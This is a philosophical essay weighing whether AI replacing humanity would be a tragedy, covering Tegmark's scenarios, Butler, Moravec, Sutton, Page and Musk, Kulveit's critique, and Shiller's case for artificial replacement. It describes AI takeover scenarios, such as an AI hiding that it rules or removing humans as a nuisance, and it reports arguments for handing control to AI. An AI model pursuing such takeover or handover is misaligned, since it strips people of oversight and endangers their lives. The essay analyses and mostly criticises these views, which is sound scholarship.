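# Would It Be a Tragedy if AI Replaced Humanity? Pride in a Successor and Regret at Our Own End

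## What it would mean for AI to supplant humanity

Artificial intelligence would supplant humanity if it replaced people as the main bearer of civilisation, doing most of the discovering, building and governing. Some humans might still be alive, or none. The being or population that takes humanity's place is its successor, and successionism is the view that AI should succeed humanity, or may rightly do so, even if humans die out. Few people seem to hold this view. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in remarks that Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats, said that they are few but hold positions of great influence.

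### Four scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark imagined a dozen futures with and without advanced AI in his book *Life 3.0*, which Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, boils down to a line or two each. For the question of supplanting, four scenarios matter most:

1. Killing: machines destroy humanity.
2. Dying out: people have fewer children, or none, while machines carry on.
3. Disempowerment: humans live on but no longer decide how the world goes.
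4. Transformation: humans merge with machines or otherwise become posthuman, which means that they descend from humans or human culture but are no longer human.

AI could supplant humanity by killing people, a scenario familiar from films. In the version Tegmark calls "Conquerors", an AI judges humans to be a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources and gets rid of them by a method they do not understand.

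Humanity could die out without violence, and very slowly. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and eight billion people would take about 33 generations, roughly a thousand years, to dwindle to a single person. If people stopped having children, humanity would die out in little more than a century. Tegmark's "Descendants" is close to this scenario. In it, AIs replace humans but allow them a graceful exit, and the humans see the AIs as proud parents see a child who is cleverer than they are.

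Disempowered humans could lead very different lives. In Tegmark's "Zookeeper" scenario, an AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In his "Benevolent Dictator" scenario, everybody knows that an AI runs society, and most people approve. In his "Protector God" scenario, the AI hides so well that many humans doubt it exists, so they still feel in control when they are not.

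Some people advocate this third scenario, and others are merely resigned to it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an AI developer at a large laboratory who expects humanity to be permanently disempowered under an AI that he hopes will be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everybody dying. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people ought to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI, provided that the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested, and that they revise their values through philosophical reflection. *AI: ‘Handoverism’* (Parekh, 2026) defines "handoverism" as the idea that humanity will, or should, give AI control of its future, gently and by choice.

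Whether a voluntary handover counts as disempowerment seems to depend on whether people can take the power back. Shareholders who let a chief executive run the firm have not lost control of it so long as they can dismiss her. If they could never dismiss her, having once appointed her freely would make little difference.

### A distinct successor or a changed humanity

Transformation differs from the other three scenarios because humans merge with machines, so the successor is a changed version of us rather than a separate machine that kills, outlasts or rules us. A rough test is whether anybody alive today could become one of the successors. Nobody could become a machine that engineers built from scratch. But a person might become posthuman gradually, through drugs, implants and edited genes, or all at once by having her brain copied into software, though philosophers dispute whether a person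 could survive that. Some cases don't fit clearly into either group, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's "mind children", intelligent machines regarded as humanity's offspring by culture rather than by genes.

The philosopher Émile Torres, a persistent critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, thinks current talk of successionism harmfully blurs this distinction. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that journalists apply the term only to people who want autonomous machines to inherit the world. That leaves out a larger camp, who want our biological species to be replaced by posthumans that are extensions of ourselves. Many in this camp reject successionism because they object to machines that would displace us. They hope instead for an AI obedient enough to help them upload their minds and join it. Torres considers both camps "pro-extinctionist"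 and thinks they disagree only about which kind of human extinction they want.

Torres accepts that someone could want posthumans to exist and ordinary humans to survive alongside them, and calls this the "coexistence view", in contrast to the "replacement view". But Torres thinks coexistence would not last, because posthumans would have little reason to keep us. Ordinary humans would be useless to them and would keep using resources that the posthumans could put to purposes they thought better.

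The complaint about the word is a good one, but accepting it doesn't require accepting everything Torres builds on it. The argument against coexistence shows at most that posthumans would have a motive to get rid of us. People have had similar motives towards many animals and have sometimes set up nature reserves instead. Torres also has no count of how many people want replacement by transformation, only a set of quotations, some of them mild. For example, Torres cites Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, for writing that digital minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, but concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out.

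Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is a better example because he wrote about merging at some length in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post. He argues that superhuman AI is coming unless we destroy ourselves first, and that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He concludes that a merge is "probably our best-case scenario", because it would put everybody on one team. Otherwise, he guesses, humans will be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the operating system.) The weak step in this argument is the claim about conflict, which assumes that a superhuman AI would want to be dominant.

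It is unclear what Altman means by merging. The post says that we could plug electrodes into our brains or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot", and that the merge has already begun, since phones and social media feeds steer what people do and feel. Torres gives stronger examples in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*: Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud, and he has signed up with a company that hopes to make this possible after his death. By June 2025 he was writing that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools that elevate people and "not entities to replace them".

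A successful merge with AI could be seen as humanity's survival or as its end. Torres, in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, says it would be the end, because our species disappears even in Altman's "good case". The essay in The Nation proposes a line between technologies that enhance humans as humans and those that would turn us into something else. This is plausible at the extremes, since a pacemaker does not make anyone posthuman and a mind running on a server might be posthuman. The line is less clear for electrodes in the brain, which Torres lists as a harmless enhancement when they treat Parkinson's disease and Altman lists as a way to merge. Some people favour merging because they see it as the way for humans to stay in charge. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* predicts a "fusion of man and machine" and expresses doubt that humans could otherwise keep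 their collective grasp on the world.

Writers use "extinction" in several ways, so the word alone does not settle what it would mean for AI to supplant humanity. In an essay for Salon (2023), Torres uses "terminal extinction" for *Homo sapiens* dying out forever, and "final extinction" for its dying out forever and leaving no successors. In a comment under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, "terminal extinction" means that there are no successors, and "phyletic extinction" means that *Homo sapiens* has turned into a posthuman species. If machines killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilisation, that would be terminal extinction by the Salon definition but not by the one in the comment.

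"Humanity" is also hard to define. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that robs everyone of the ability to reason. The species would survive, but without science, art or complex language, and she suspects that many of us would say humanity had not survived. But if humanity consists in certain abilities and achievements, it could also continue without any humans, in machines that had them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom she cites, defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, which would clearly include a machine civilisation. Two people can therefore both say they oppose the extinction of humanity, even if one of them would be content for humans to die out.

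Slogans can also be unclear about what would happen to humans. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), many readers took him to mean that superintelligence should replace our species. He may have meant that, but his sentence is about the bootloader's success and leaves open whether humans would afterwards be dead, idle or uploaded.

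### Some terms for talking about value

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A dog has it, but a thermostat, as far as anyone can tell, does not. Whether a machine successor would be sentient is an open question, and the answer matters a great deal to whether its replacing us would be a tragedy.

The impersonal value of an outcome is goodness that does not depend on whether the outcome is better for any particular individual. Suppose a couple put off conceiving for three months while the woman recovers from an infection, and then have a healthy child. If they had not waited, they would have had a different, sicker child. The delay did not make the healthy child better off, because she would never have existed without it. Anyone who still thinks it was better that the couple waited is appealing to impersonal value.

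On the person-affecting view, by contrast, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. A couple who decide against a third child have not made things worse for that child, because there is no such child. Most people find this natural, though it is hard to explain on the same view why the other couple did well to wait.

Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake rather than for what it brings about. Money has value because of what it buys, but most people would say that a friendship has value apart from the favours friends do each other. Finneron-Burns argues that we can respect the final value of the Great Sphinx of Giza and want it to last without wanting more Sphinxes. She adds that humanity is more like a forest than the Sphinx. A person can cherish a forest without wanting more forests, but trees die, and the forest will disappear unless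 someone plants new ones.

Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes two reasons to prevent extinction. One is the welfare of the people who would otherwise live in the future. The other, added by several recent theorists, is that humanity itself has final value. The difference matters more if humanity has a successor, because sentient machines could make up for the lost welfare, but it is much less obvious that they could make up for the loss of humanity.

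### Four questions that run together

"Replace" has several senses, and people who ask whether it would be a tragedy if AI replaced us may also be asking any of four things: whether the replacement would be bad, whom it would be bad for, whether it would be wrong to bring it about, and whether grief or pride would be a fitting response. An emotion is fitting when its object has the features the emotion presents it as having. Grief over a real loss is fitting, but terror of a harmless spider is not, because the spider is not dangerous.

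Answers can differ widely on the dying-out scenario, in which people freely choose to have fewer and fewer children over some centuries. The last humans live long and comfortable lives, and the machines then go on with mathematics, music and space exploration.

Someone who cares only about the sum of welfare cannot tell whether it would be bad for AI to supplant humanity until she knows whether the machines are sentient. If they are, and their lives go well, the world may be better than before. If they are not, all the welfare that future people would have had is lost and nothing replaces it. Someone who thinks that humanity has final value will see a loss in either case, though perhaps not a decisive one.

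If humanity ended because people chose not to have children, nobody would die early, so it is harder to say whom the end would be bad for. The children they chose not to have would never exist, and on the person-affecting view they cannot be victims. Only the last few generations could be harmed, and they might find it dispiriting to live among empty schools, or might not mind. So a person can consistently think that the end of humanity would be very bad, but bad for hardly anyone.

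It is difficult to find a culprit in the story so far, because each couple made a choice that was theirs to make. But if a company had caused the fall in births by secretly putting a contraceptive in the water, it would have done a terrible thing, even if the world centuries later looked exactly as it does in the first version, with the same machines playing the same music. People who argue only about the merits of the successor will miss this, because the successor is the same in both versions.

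Feelings need not follow any of these verdicts. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an abstract, impersonal standpoint it does not matter when humanity disappears. But he thinks it is reasonable for us to care from our own standpoint, because we want successors who will think about us and our work, much as we want children to whom we can leave something we value. If he is right, the last humans could be sad without being mistaken about how good the universe will be without them. Similarly, a village school might close because a better one has opened down the road. The pupils are better off and nobody has done anything wrong, but a teacher who spent thirty years there may still cry on the last day. If she helped plan the new school, she may also be proud of it.

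In the killing scenario, by contrast, nearly everyone would say that the outcome would be bad, that it would be bad for the billions who died, that anyone who arranged it would have done wrong, and that grief would be fitting for any survivors. Because these answers agree, someone who has only that scenario in mind will see no need to separate the questions, and is likely to mistake a defence of humanity dying out for a defence of murder.

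## The case for welcoming machines as our descendants

One reason to welcome machine successors is that people would have built and taught them. If a couple's daughter becomes a better violinist than either of them and takes her mother's seat in the orchestra, both parents may be delighted. Several writers think that people could see intelligent machines in the same way. The machines would carry on work that people began, and if they did it better than we had, that would be partly our success.

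The argument depends on our relationship to the machines, not on how good they are. By contrast, the philosopher Derek Shiller argues for replacing humanity with beings whose lives would go better than ours, and the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella would accept only a successor that met a demanding standard. Parents want a child to do well because she is theirs, and they rarely require her to have a better life than their own or to meet a demanding standard.

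### From Butler to Sutton

The idea that machines will succeed us is older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote a letter to a Christchurch newspaper titled "Darwin Among the Machines", which is included in his *Canterbury Pieces*. He wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", because people keep the machines that serve them best, much as natural selection keeps the fittest animals. He expected the machines to treat us quite kindly, as we treat horses and dogs, because they would need people to feed, mend and breed them. Then he called for war to the death against every machine. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, because the letter also discusses courtship between steam engines.

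Two years later, in "Lucubratio Ebria", Butler took the other side. He now saw a machine as a limb that we keep outside the body, and thought it a mistake to treat machines as separate creatures that might defeat us. He described a train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once. He also thought that people owe much of their nature to their tools, and called us "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship".

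Butler used both ideas again in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a writer persuades his country to destroy its more recent machines. The writer is equally horrified to think that anything could ever surpass his race and that his remotest ancestors were not human. The second horror is a mistake, since everyone has nonhuman ancestors, and Butler seems to invite the reader to question the first.

Butler had called people the children of their tools, whereas Moravec saw machines as the children of people. In *Mind Children* (1988), he compared the machines of his day to newborns that need constant attention. He predicted that they would become as complex as we are within a century, and eventually turn into something beyond anything we know. Robots that could think and act like humans could then carry on our cultural evolution without us. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec wrote that intelligent machines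 would grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values, so we could view them as "children of our minds".

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) that robots will inherit the Earth, but that they will be our children. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future, since our biological descendants would in time become strange to us too. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), has urged people in talks to prepare for succession by AI and not to resist it. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) quotes him as saying that we guide and teach our children, but "ultimately, they grow into their own beings", and that AI will be no different.

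### The argument step by step

Nobody on this list sets the argument out in quite this form, but their claims fit together as follows:

1. Culture now shapes people more than genes do.
2. Intelligent machines would inherit our culture.
3. Every generation gives way to one with different values.
4. So people who are hostile to machine heirs are really hostile to change, and would have to object to their own great-grandchildren too.

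The first step has considerable support. A baby born today has nearly the same genes as a baby born ten thousand years ago, yet one will grow up to drive a car and the other grew up to hunt deer. Almost all the differences between their lives are cultural. But this doesn't show that culture explains most of what they are. Two cakes made from the same batter may differ only in their icing, even though icing is a small part of each. A chimpanzee raised in a human home hears the same conversation as the children but never joins in, because it lacks the genes that the children share with the deer hunter. Since all humans have those genes, we hardly notice how much they matter, and a machine would not have them.

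"Inherit" in the second step could mean either having our culture or valuing it. A man who inherits his grandmother's letters might treasure them or merely keep them. A machine that had learned from every love poem ever written would have our culture at least in the sense that a library has it. Moravec's argument depends on more than that. He said the robots would learn everything they knew from us and that their goals would imitate ours. If so, they would be heirs in a fuller sense, at least at first.

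The third step is true. A devout farmer of 1700 would be appalled by how his descendants live, and few of us think he should have had the power to stop us. Our own descendants will probably appall us too. But we would be right to resist some changes. If a woman learned that her great-grandchildren would keep slaves, she could reasonably be dismayed and try to prevent it, while accepting that they will dress, vote and pray in ways she dislikes. She also takes for granted that they will share much with her. They will presumably fear pain, get bored, laugh at people who fall over and love their own children. These constants come largely from shared genes, which count for little in the first step, so a machine's values could differ from ours far more than any grandchild's have.

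So the conclusion doesn't follow. A person can accept change in general and still object to this change. The argument does defeat the objection that machine heirs would be bad simply because they would be different, or because engineers would make them out of silicon. Anyone with only that complaint is in the position of Butler's writer in *Erewhon*. But most people's complaints are more specific. They don't want anybody to kill them or take control of their lives, and they don't want the world to belong to machines that feel nothing. The argument from descent supports only the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable. Kulveit accuses successionists of defending that claim and then relying on a much bolder one, that the kinds of succession likely to happen if nobody prevents them would be good.

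### What Moravec expected for humans

Moravec thought that people should retire. In *Superhumanism* (1995), Charles Platt's interview with him for Wired, he predicted that by about 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. Governments would tax the robot-run companies and pay everybody a pension for life. In Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec explained that this might happen in steps, with the state lowering the retirement age until it reached birth as automation pushed people out of work. He admitted to having "free-market reflexes" but saw no alternative to redistribution, because incentives to work harder would be pointless when even the best workers couldn't compete with the machines.

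Retired humans would still have one job, writing the laws that made robot companies pay their taxes, stay small enough to control and restrain any rogues among them. Moravec told Platt that this would be the most important thing humanity ever did. When Platt objected that the arrangement sounded unstable, Moravec agreed. People who did not want a lifelong pension could instead change themselves, for example by having a robot surgeon copy their brain into a machine layer by layer.

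He did not expect the retirement to last. Sooner or later a company with a research station in space would go bankrupt and leave its robots unsupervised. They would compete, evolve and turn nearby matter into machinery for thinking, and eventually they would want the Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, though he thought the takeover would be quick and painless.

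Moravec gave several answers to what would then be left of us. He said that our successors would be curious about us, as we are about the origins of life, and that they would re-create our whole civilisation in simulation, atom by atom, because this would take them very little effort. An excerpt from a book he was then writing, which Blair prints after the interview, describes an expanding bubble of machine thought that memorises whole biospheres as it consumes them. Without noticing, their inhabitants live on as memories in far larger minds, where they are safer than before. But Moravec is much less encouraging in a passage of *Mind Children* that Charles Rubin (2003) quotes in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*. Even people who had moved their minds into machines would have to keep replacing parts of themselves to stay competitive, until their present memories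 and interests ended up at best in "a dusty archive".

These fates are very different, because in the simulation we are still alive in some sense, whereas nobody need ever open the archive. The historical interest is real, but it is not obvious that being studied is good for us, any more than palaeontologists' interest is good for trilobites. Parents usually hope that a child will care about them or live by some of what they taught her, and being a subject of her research would be a poor substitute.

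### Are machines like children?

Much of the argument's appeal comes from calling the machines our "children". The comparison has to hold in several respects, and it holds better in some than in others.

Machines would not begin in our bodies as biological children do, but this matters less than one might think, because adoptive parents are parents too. Moravec himself had two stepchildren, and cancer treatment had left him infertile. When Platt asked whether robots were a substitute for biological children, Moravec said he had been obsessed with robots long before the cancer. A harder question is whose children the machines would be. Couples normally choose to have a child, whereas a few companies choose to build AI, and nearly everyone else contributes only by having written things the systems learn from. Their position may resemble that of a man whose sperm a clinic used without asking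 him, who might have a daughter but would have no obvious duty to leave her his house.

It is more doubtful that the machines would resemble us. Moravec, quoted by Kulveit, called them "ourselves in more potent form", but he also looked forward to a robot shaped like a bush, with a trillion limbs, that could break up into a cloud of tiny fliers. Bodies may not matter much, but minds surely do, and the successors that Butler described in 1863 would never feel ambition, shame, sorrow or regret. Parents would worry about a child who felt none of these. Human children resemble their parents in thousands of ways that nobody planned, whereas a machine will resemble us only as far as its training or its designers happen to make it. The most important resemblance may be sentience. If the machines had no experiences at all, it would be odd to call them our children, however well they did.

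Sutton is right that good parents let go of their children, but they have watched the child's character for eighteen years, and if she turns out badly, other people can restrain her because she is one adult among billions. Nobody could restrain a successor that had taken over from everybody. The childhood that Moravec planned for his robots is also uncomfortable. He told Platt that separate programs would deliver internal punishments and rewards to shape what a robot liked to do, and that the early generations would "still be in our thrall". Platt compares their owners to slave owners whose servants never complain. A parent who raised a child this way could hardly expect her gratitude. So anyone who takes the analogy seriously seems to have to either give up breeding machines to clean our bathrooms or accept that they are equipment and that their inheriting the Earth has nothing to do with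 family.

Parents also feel affection for a child before they know anything about her, which is largely why they don't need her to be better than other people's children. Moravec plainly felt something similar. Platt noticed that he chuckled, like a father remembering a baby's first steps, over his first successful robot, which took five hours to travel ninety feet. Most people have no such feelings about machines, and an argument can't give them any. Telling someone she should be glad about her successors because they are her children, when she feels no kinship with them, is a bit like introducing her to a stranger and saying he is her son. She might come to love him, but being told this gives her little reason to.

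The analogy between machines and children is weakest on what happens to the parents. Moravec told Platt that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them. But children don't kill their parents, who die of old age, whereas in Moravec's own forecast the machines take the planet while people are still using it. The takeover is painless, but that does little to excuse it, since a son who smothers his mother in her sleep to get the house has still murdered her.

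If humanity dwindled only because people chose to have fewer children, the comparison would be much closer, since nobody would die early. But we already have human children, and Kulveit observes that most people want them to inherit the future. He thinks succession would therefore have to come about mainly by force or trickery. A father may admire his most gifted child without leaving her everything, and if he did leave her everything, his other children would have a grievance.

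### Moravec's critics

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, thought *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt reports this without Weizenbaum's reasons, and adds that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice described Moravec's ideas as "horrific" in a review. The comparison with *Mein Kampf* is unfair to Moravec's intentions, since he wanted nobody hurt and everybody to have a generous pension, but his book could still be dangerous. A reader convinced that a superior kind of being is destined to displace the people now alive will probably do less to protect them, and might think it foolish to try.

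One of Moravec's two replies to this sort of worry was that nobody would be forced into anything. He told Platt that people would choose to buy a robot that cleaned the house, then one that learned, then one that seemed to love them, and that they would like each one. He may well have been right that people would buy them, but people can agree to each purchase without agreeing to the eventual result, the end of the species. When Platt asked about people who did not want any of this, Moravec said they would get used to it.

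His other reply was that nobody could stop it. He said progress was a rolling boulder and people like him were mosquitoes pushing at it. He made the same case at Stanford in April 2000, in a debate Douglas Hofstadter had organised on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued that new technologies would let small groups or even individuals cause enormous destruction, for example with engineered diseases. Moravec answered that most of the apprehension was fear of change, because people know what they have been but not what they will become. He said societies develop defences against new weapons much as bodies develop immune systems. He also argued that competition between companies made the chance of halting the technology practically zero.

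The fear-of-change reply repeats the fourth step of the argument, and it doesn't answer Joy, who was worried about a plague. A person can fear a plague without fearing change. The reply about defences does address his worry, though it amounts to a hope that they will arrive in time. Even if the machines were unstoppable, that would give us no reason to welcome them, just as most people don't welcome death even though no one has yet found a way to stop it.

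Rubin, a political theorist, wrote the most thorough of these criticisms. He first questions the word "we". People who look forward to living as software assume that they will still be themselves, but a being with perfect memory, new senses and vastly faster thought would have little in common with the person it started from. Adults don't remember being babies and must take other people's word that they are the infant in the photograph, and Rubin thinks the link to a machine would be at least as weak. This is a serious problem for uploading but much less of one for mind children, because parents do not expect to *be* their children. Moravec could have given up the claim that anyone survives personally, and the passage about the dusty archive suggests that he had already partly done so.

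Rubin also objects that writers who describe the machine future as attractive are only projecting their own tastes onto it. One of our distant ancestors was a large-eyed, lemur-like creature that could not have imagined a good human life and would be terrified in a modern city. We probably share far more with that creature than machine successors would share with us. Moravec could reply that the creature's terror would not show there was anything wrong with cities, and that it is no tragedy that its descendants play chess. That seems right, but it doesn't give us reason to welcome the successors, because if we can't understand their lives well enough to condemn them, we can't understand them well enough to welcome them either.

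I think most readers will agree that Rubin's best argument is that traces of humanity might not persist in the machines. Traces of older brains are said to persist in ours, but evolution keeps old parts because it builds haphazardly on whatever is already there. Beings who design themselves can throw things out, and successors who shared Moravec's opinions would throw out a great deal. He complained of having a "Stone Age brain" and resented his own "very insistent drives", which took enormous effort to satisfy and were never satisfied for long.

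A decent reply is that what a being keeps when it can change itself depends on what it already values. A woman who could edit her own character would not necessarily delete her love for her sister. If the first machines cared about what we care about, they might work to keep caring about it. Moravec was badly placed to make this reply because he had spent years arguing that human nature was obsolete.

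Rubin also asks why the machines should treat a defeated competitor as a parent rather than as prey. Moravec thought that war among the robots would be rare, since fighting wastes energy and leaves both sides weak enough for a third to eat. This may hold between equals, but it doesn't protect the very weak, because attacking them takes hardly any energy.

### Page, Musk and "speciesism"

In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of speciesism, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. Musk says he replied that he was in favour of humans. Max Tegmark, who witnessed an argument between them at a party, writes in *Life 3.0* that Page saw digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, while Musk kept asking how anyone could be sure it would not destroy everything we care about.

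The charge would be fair against somebody who thought a machine's pain mattered less because it was a machine's, but not against somebody who merely doesn't want to be displaced. Someone could give a Martian's suffering exactly the same weight as a neighbour's and still object to Martians taking over the town.

The accusation is also hard to reconcile with the argument that machines are our children. Calling Musk a speciesist implies that he should be impartial and stop favouring his own kind, whereas calling the machines our children appeals to partiality, since people favour their children because they are theirs. If it is all right to favour one's own, humans may favour humans. If it is not, it hardly matters whether the machines are ours, and a fleet of equally impressive aliens would deserve the same welcome. I suppose Moravec would reply that a shared culture is a good reason for partiality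 and a shared species is not. But people are partial to newborn babies, who have no culture yet, and to relatives with severe dementia, who have lost most of theirs.

By October 2026, Musk seemed to some people to have changed sides. In 2014 he had written that he hoped we were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but his later post called the spread of superintelligence to the stars a great success for such a bootloader. Torres reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, found the post terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Torres also cites Dean Ball of OpenAI, who read the post as a claim that we are building a successor species and noted that Musk had recently suggested that AI models might have interests that count morally.

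The post doesn't say what would happen to humans, so the darker reading may or may not be right. The post's metaphor gives that reading some support, because it is much colder than Moravec's. A grown child may still want her parents around, but a computer that has started up doesn't need its bootloader again until it restarts.

### Why people might come to believe it

Kulveit hypothesizes that such views spread because they relieve discomfort about building AI. Most people who build advanced AI have heard that it might be catastrophic and build it anyway, which is uncomfortable because nearly everybody wants to be the hero of their own story. The thought that machines may make one's talents pointless is also sad, extinction is frightening, and nobody likes to be on the losing side of history. The idea that AI is our rightful heir is very attractive because it removes all these discomforts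 at once, making the builder a sort of parent and the ending a happy one. Kulveit expects the discomfort, and so the appeal of such ideas, to be strongest among people close to the work. He accepts that people can also relieve the discomfort by deciding that the risk is low or that it is better for the good guys to build advanced AI first.

This is plausible, but Kulveit offers no survey or experiment to support it, and it fits some believers better than others. Butler had nothing to feel guilty about in 1863. Moravec was building little dancing men at the age of four, and he was fond of robots long before he had any reason to worry about them. Kulveit could answer that he is explaining why the idea spreads, which may differ from how its inventors arrived at it.

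Even if Kulveit is right about why people believe in successionism, it may still be true. A mother may believe that her son is innocent of a burglary because she could not bear it if he were guilty, but he may still be innocent, and we have to look at the evidence to find out. Kulveit sets aside the question of truth for most of his essay and explains in an appendix why he thinks successionism is false and dangerous. A similar psychological explanation could apply to people who reject successionism. They may believe that the universe would be poorer without humans because they like to feel important.

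An explanation like Kulveit's can give us reason to put less weight on other people's opinions. A mother's confidence that her son is innocent is not evidence that he is, because she would be confident either way. Similarly, if engineers would find the idea of mind children appealing whether or not it was true, the number who believe it is very weak evidence for it, and an engineer who is drawn to it has a reason to recheck the argument.

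## The argument that better lives should replace ours

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) claims that if we could fill the world with artificial beings whose lives were much better than human lives, the decent thing would be to let our species die out to make room for them. Moravec wanted people to welcome intelligent machines because the machines would be ours, but Shiller's argument would apply equally to machines that were not. A person could accept it without feeling any affection for machines, so long as she cared how well future lives go.

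### Two assumptions about artificial minds

Shiller assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish. They could fall in love, write novels full of self-doubt and enjoy a beautiful theorem. He admits that consciousness is the most controversial part of this assumption and gives only a short argument for it in a footnote. Neurons seem to control everything we do, and engineers are getting better at copying what neurons do, so they could probably build a creature that acts as we do by connecting artificial neurons in the right way. He accepts that whether such a creature would also have experiences is open to debate.

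Shiller also assumes that leaving our faults out of our creations will be comparatively easy. Evolution shaped us for survival rather than well-being, which is why our joints ache, we long to be people we cannot be, and we treat outsiders badly. Shiller thinks these are faults of our species rather than of intelligence as such, so our creations could be wise, caring, good-humoured and eternally healthy. He may well be right that an intelligent being need not be cruel, but it doesn't follow that it is easy to build one that isn't, just as parents have had little success in preventing their children from inheriting their tempers.

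### What we owe to future people

The moral part of the argument starts from the non-identity problem. If a country burns all its coal, people will move, meet and marry differently, and the people living in the hotter world a century later would never have existed under another policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made them worse off, yet it still seems wrong. Shiller therefore proposes the Future Nonmaleficence Principle: we should not improve our own well-being if doing so lowers the well-being of future generations by far more, even if our choice affects who those future people will be.

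He then argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept the Future Beneficence Principle. Under this principle, we should make future generations much better off whenever doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, again even if our choice affects who they will be.

Shiller thinks it is hard to find a difference between the two principles that would justify accepting only one. Someone might say that burning the coal does something to future people, whereas failing to help them merely allows their lives to be worse. Shiller finds this distinction highly suspect. He thinks much of its appeal comes from the difference between intending an effect and foreseeing it, and neither principle mentions intentions. Someone might also say that harming people lowers their welfare, while failing to benefit them leaves it unchanged. But when our choice determines who will exist, we don't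 raise or lower any particular future person's welfare. We can only choose between a world of worse-off people and a world of better-off people, and a rule against choosing the worse one looks much the same as a rule in favour of choosing the better one.

Shiller adds that counting harms to the future while ignoring benefits would be very awkward. Nearly every large policy will harm somebody in the distant future, so if benefits could never make up for harms, we could hardly do anything.

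### From choosing a child to choosing a species

Suppose a couple having fertility treatment can choose between two embryos, one of which is likely to grow into a happier person. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that they should choose that one. Under his principle of procreative beneficence, parents should select the child, of those they could have, whom they expect to have the best life, or one at least as good as the others. *Is there a moral obligation to conceive children under the best possible conditions?* explains that Savulescu and Guy Kahane appeal to impersonal value because the other embryo would become a different child.

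Shiller thinks the same reasoning applies to a choice between human and artificial children. If the artificial children would have better lives, he thinks it is morally irrelevant that they are made of silicon. Land, energy and effort are limited, and they might do more good supporting artificial creatures than supporting humans. He therefore defends the Artificial Replacement Thesis: once we can design artificial creatures who have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and give the resources to them. He thinks we would have a stronger reason to do this than a couple has to choose the happier child, because every later generation would benefit too.

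Savulescu's critics have doubted that parents have any such obligation. *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics* (2007) argues that he confuses reasons with obligations, and points out that even excellent parents usually do less for their children than they think ideal. According to *From Abstinence to Assistance*, Savulescu now says that other moral reasons can outweigh the duty.

Shiller is more cautious. He takes no position on whether we are obligated to replace ourselves, and says only that doing so would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He also rules out forcing the change on anyone and does not ask anyone to commit suicide. Humanity would end through generational replacement, or by shrinking sharply with each generation. People who wanted children would be free to have them. The last humans need not be lonely, because they would have each other and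 their artificial progeny.

These limits make the proposal much gentler than the phrase "engineer our extinction" suggests, but they also make it hard to see how extinction would happen. Suppose 99% of ten billion people chose to have no children. If the remaining hundred million had four children per couple, their numbers would double each generation and pass ten billion again after seven generations. Anyone who wanted humanity to die out would have to persuade almost everyone, including the children of people they had failed to persuade.

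### A worked example

Invented numbers make the argument easier to test. Suppose the same resources could support either ten billion human lives at a welfare level of 60 or twenty billion artificial lives at a level of 90. Suppose also that replacement would lower the welfare of each of the ten billion people now alive by 5 units, perhaps because they would miss having grandchildren. For one generation, the sums are as follows.

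| | Continue with humans | Replace humans |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of the next generation | 600 billion | 1,800 billion |
| Cost to people now alive | 0 | 50 billion |
| Total, if all welfare counts | 600 billion | 1,750 billion |
| Total on a person-affecting view | 0 | −50 billion |

If all welfare counts, replacement is by far the better outcome. The example assumes only that machines get more happiness from the same resources, not that their happiness matters more than a human's. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries" in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, and distinguish them from beings whose interests would count for more because of their higher moral status.

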